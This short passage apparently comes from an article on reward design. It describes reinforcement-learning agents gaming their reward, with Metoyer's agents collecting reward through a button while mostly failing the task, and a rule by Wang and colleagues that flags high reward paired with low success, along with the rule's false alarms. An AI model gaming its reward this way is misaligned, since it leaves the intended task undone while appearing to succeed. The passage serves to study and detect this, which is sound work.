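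The designer has to keep measuring success at the task to know when a new search is needed. In their reward searches, Wang and colleagues flagged any agent that averaged a reward above 0.5 but succeeded less than 20% of the time. This rule would probably have caught Metoyer's agents with the button, which collected 0.637 per episode from their needs alone and mostly failed. However, the rule can also flag an agent that is collecting early bonuses while still learning the task, and it gave false alarms for simulated running robots, whose task has no clear point of success.
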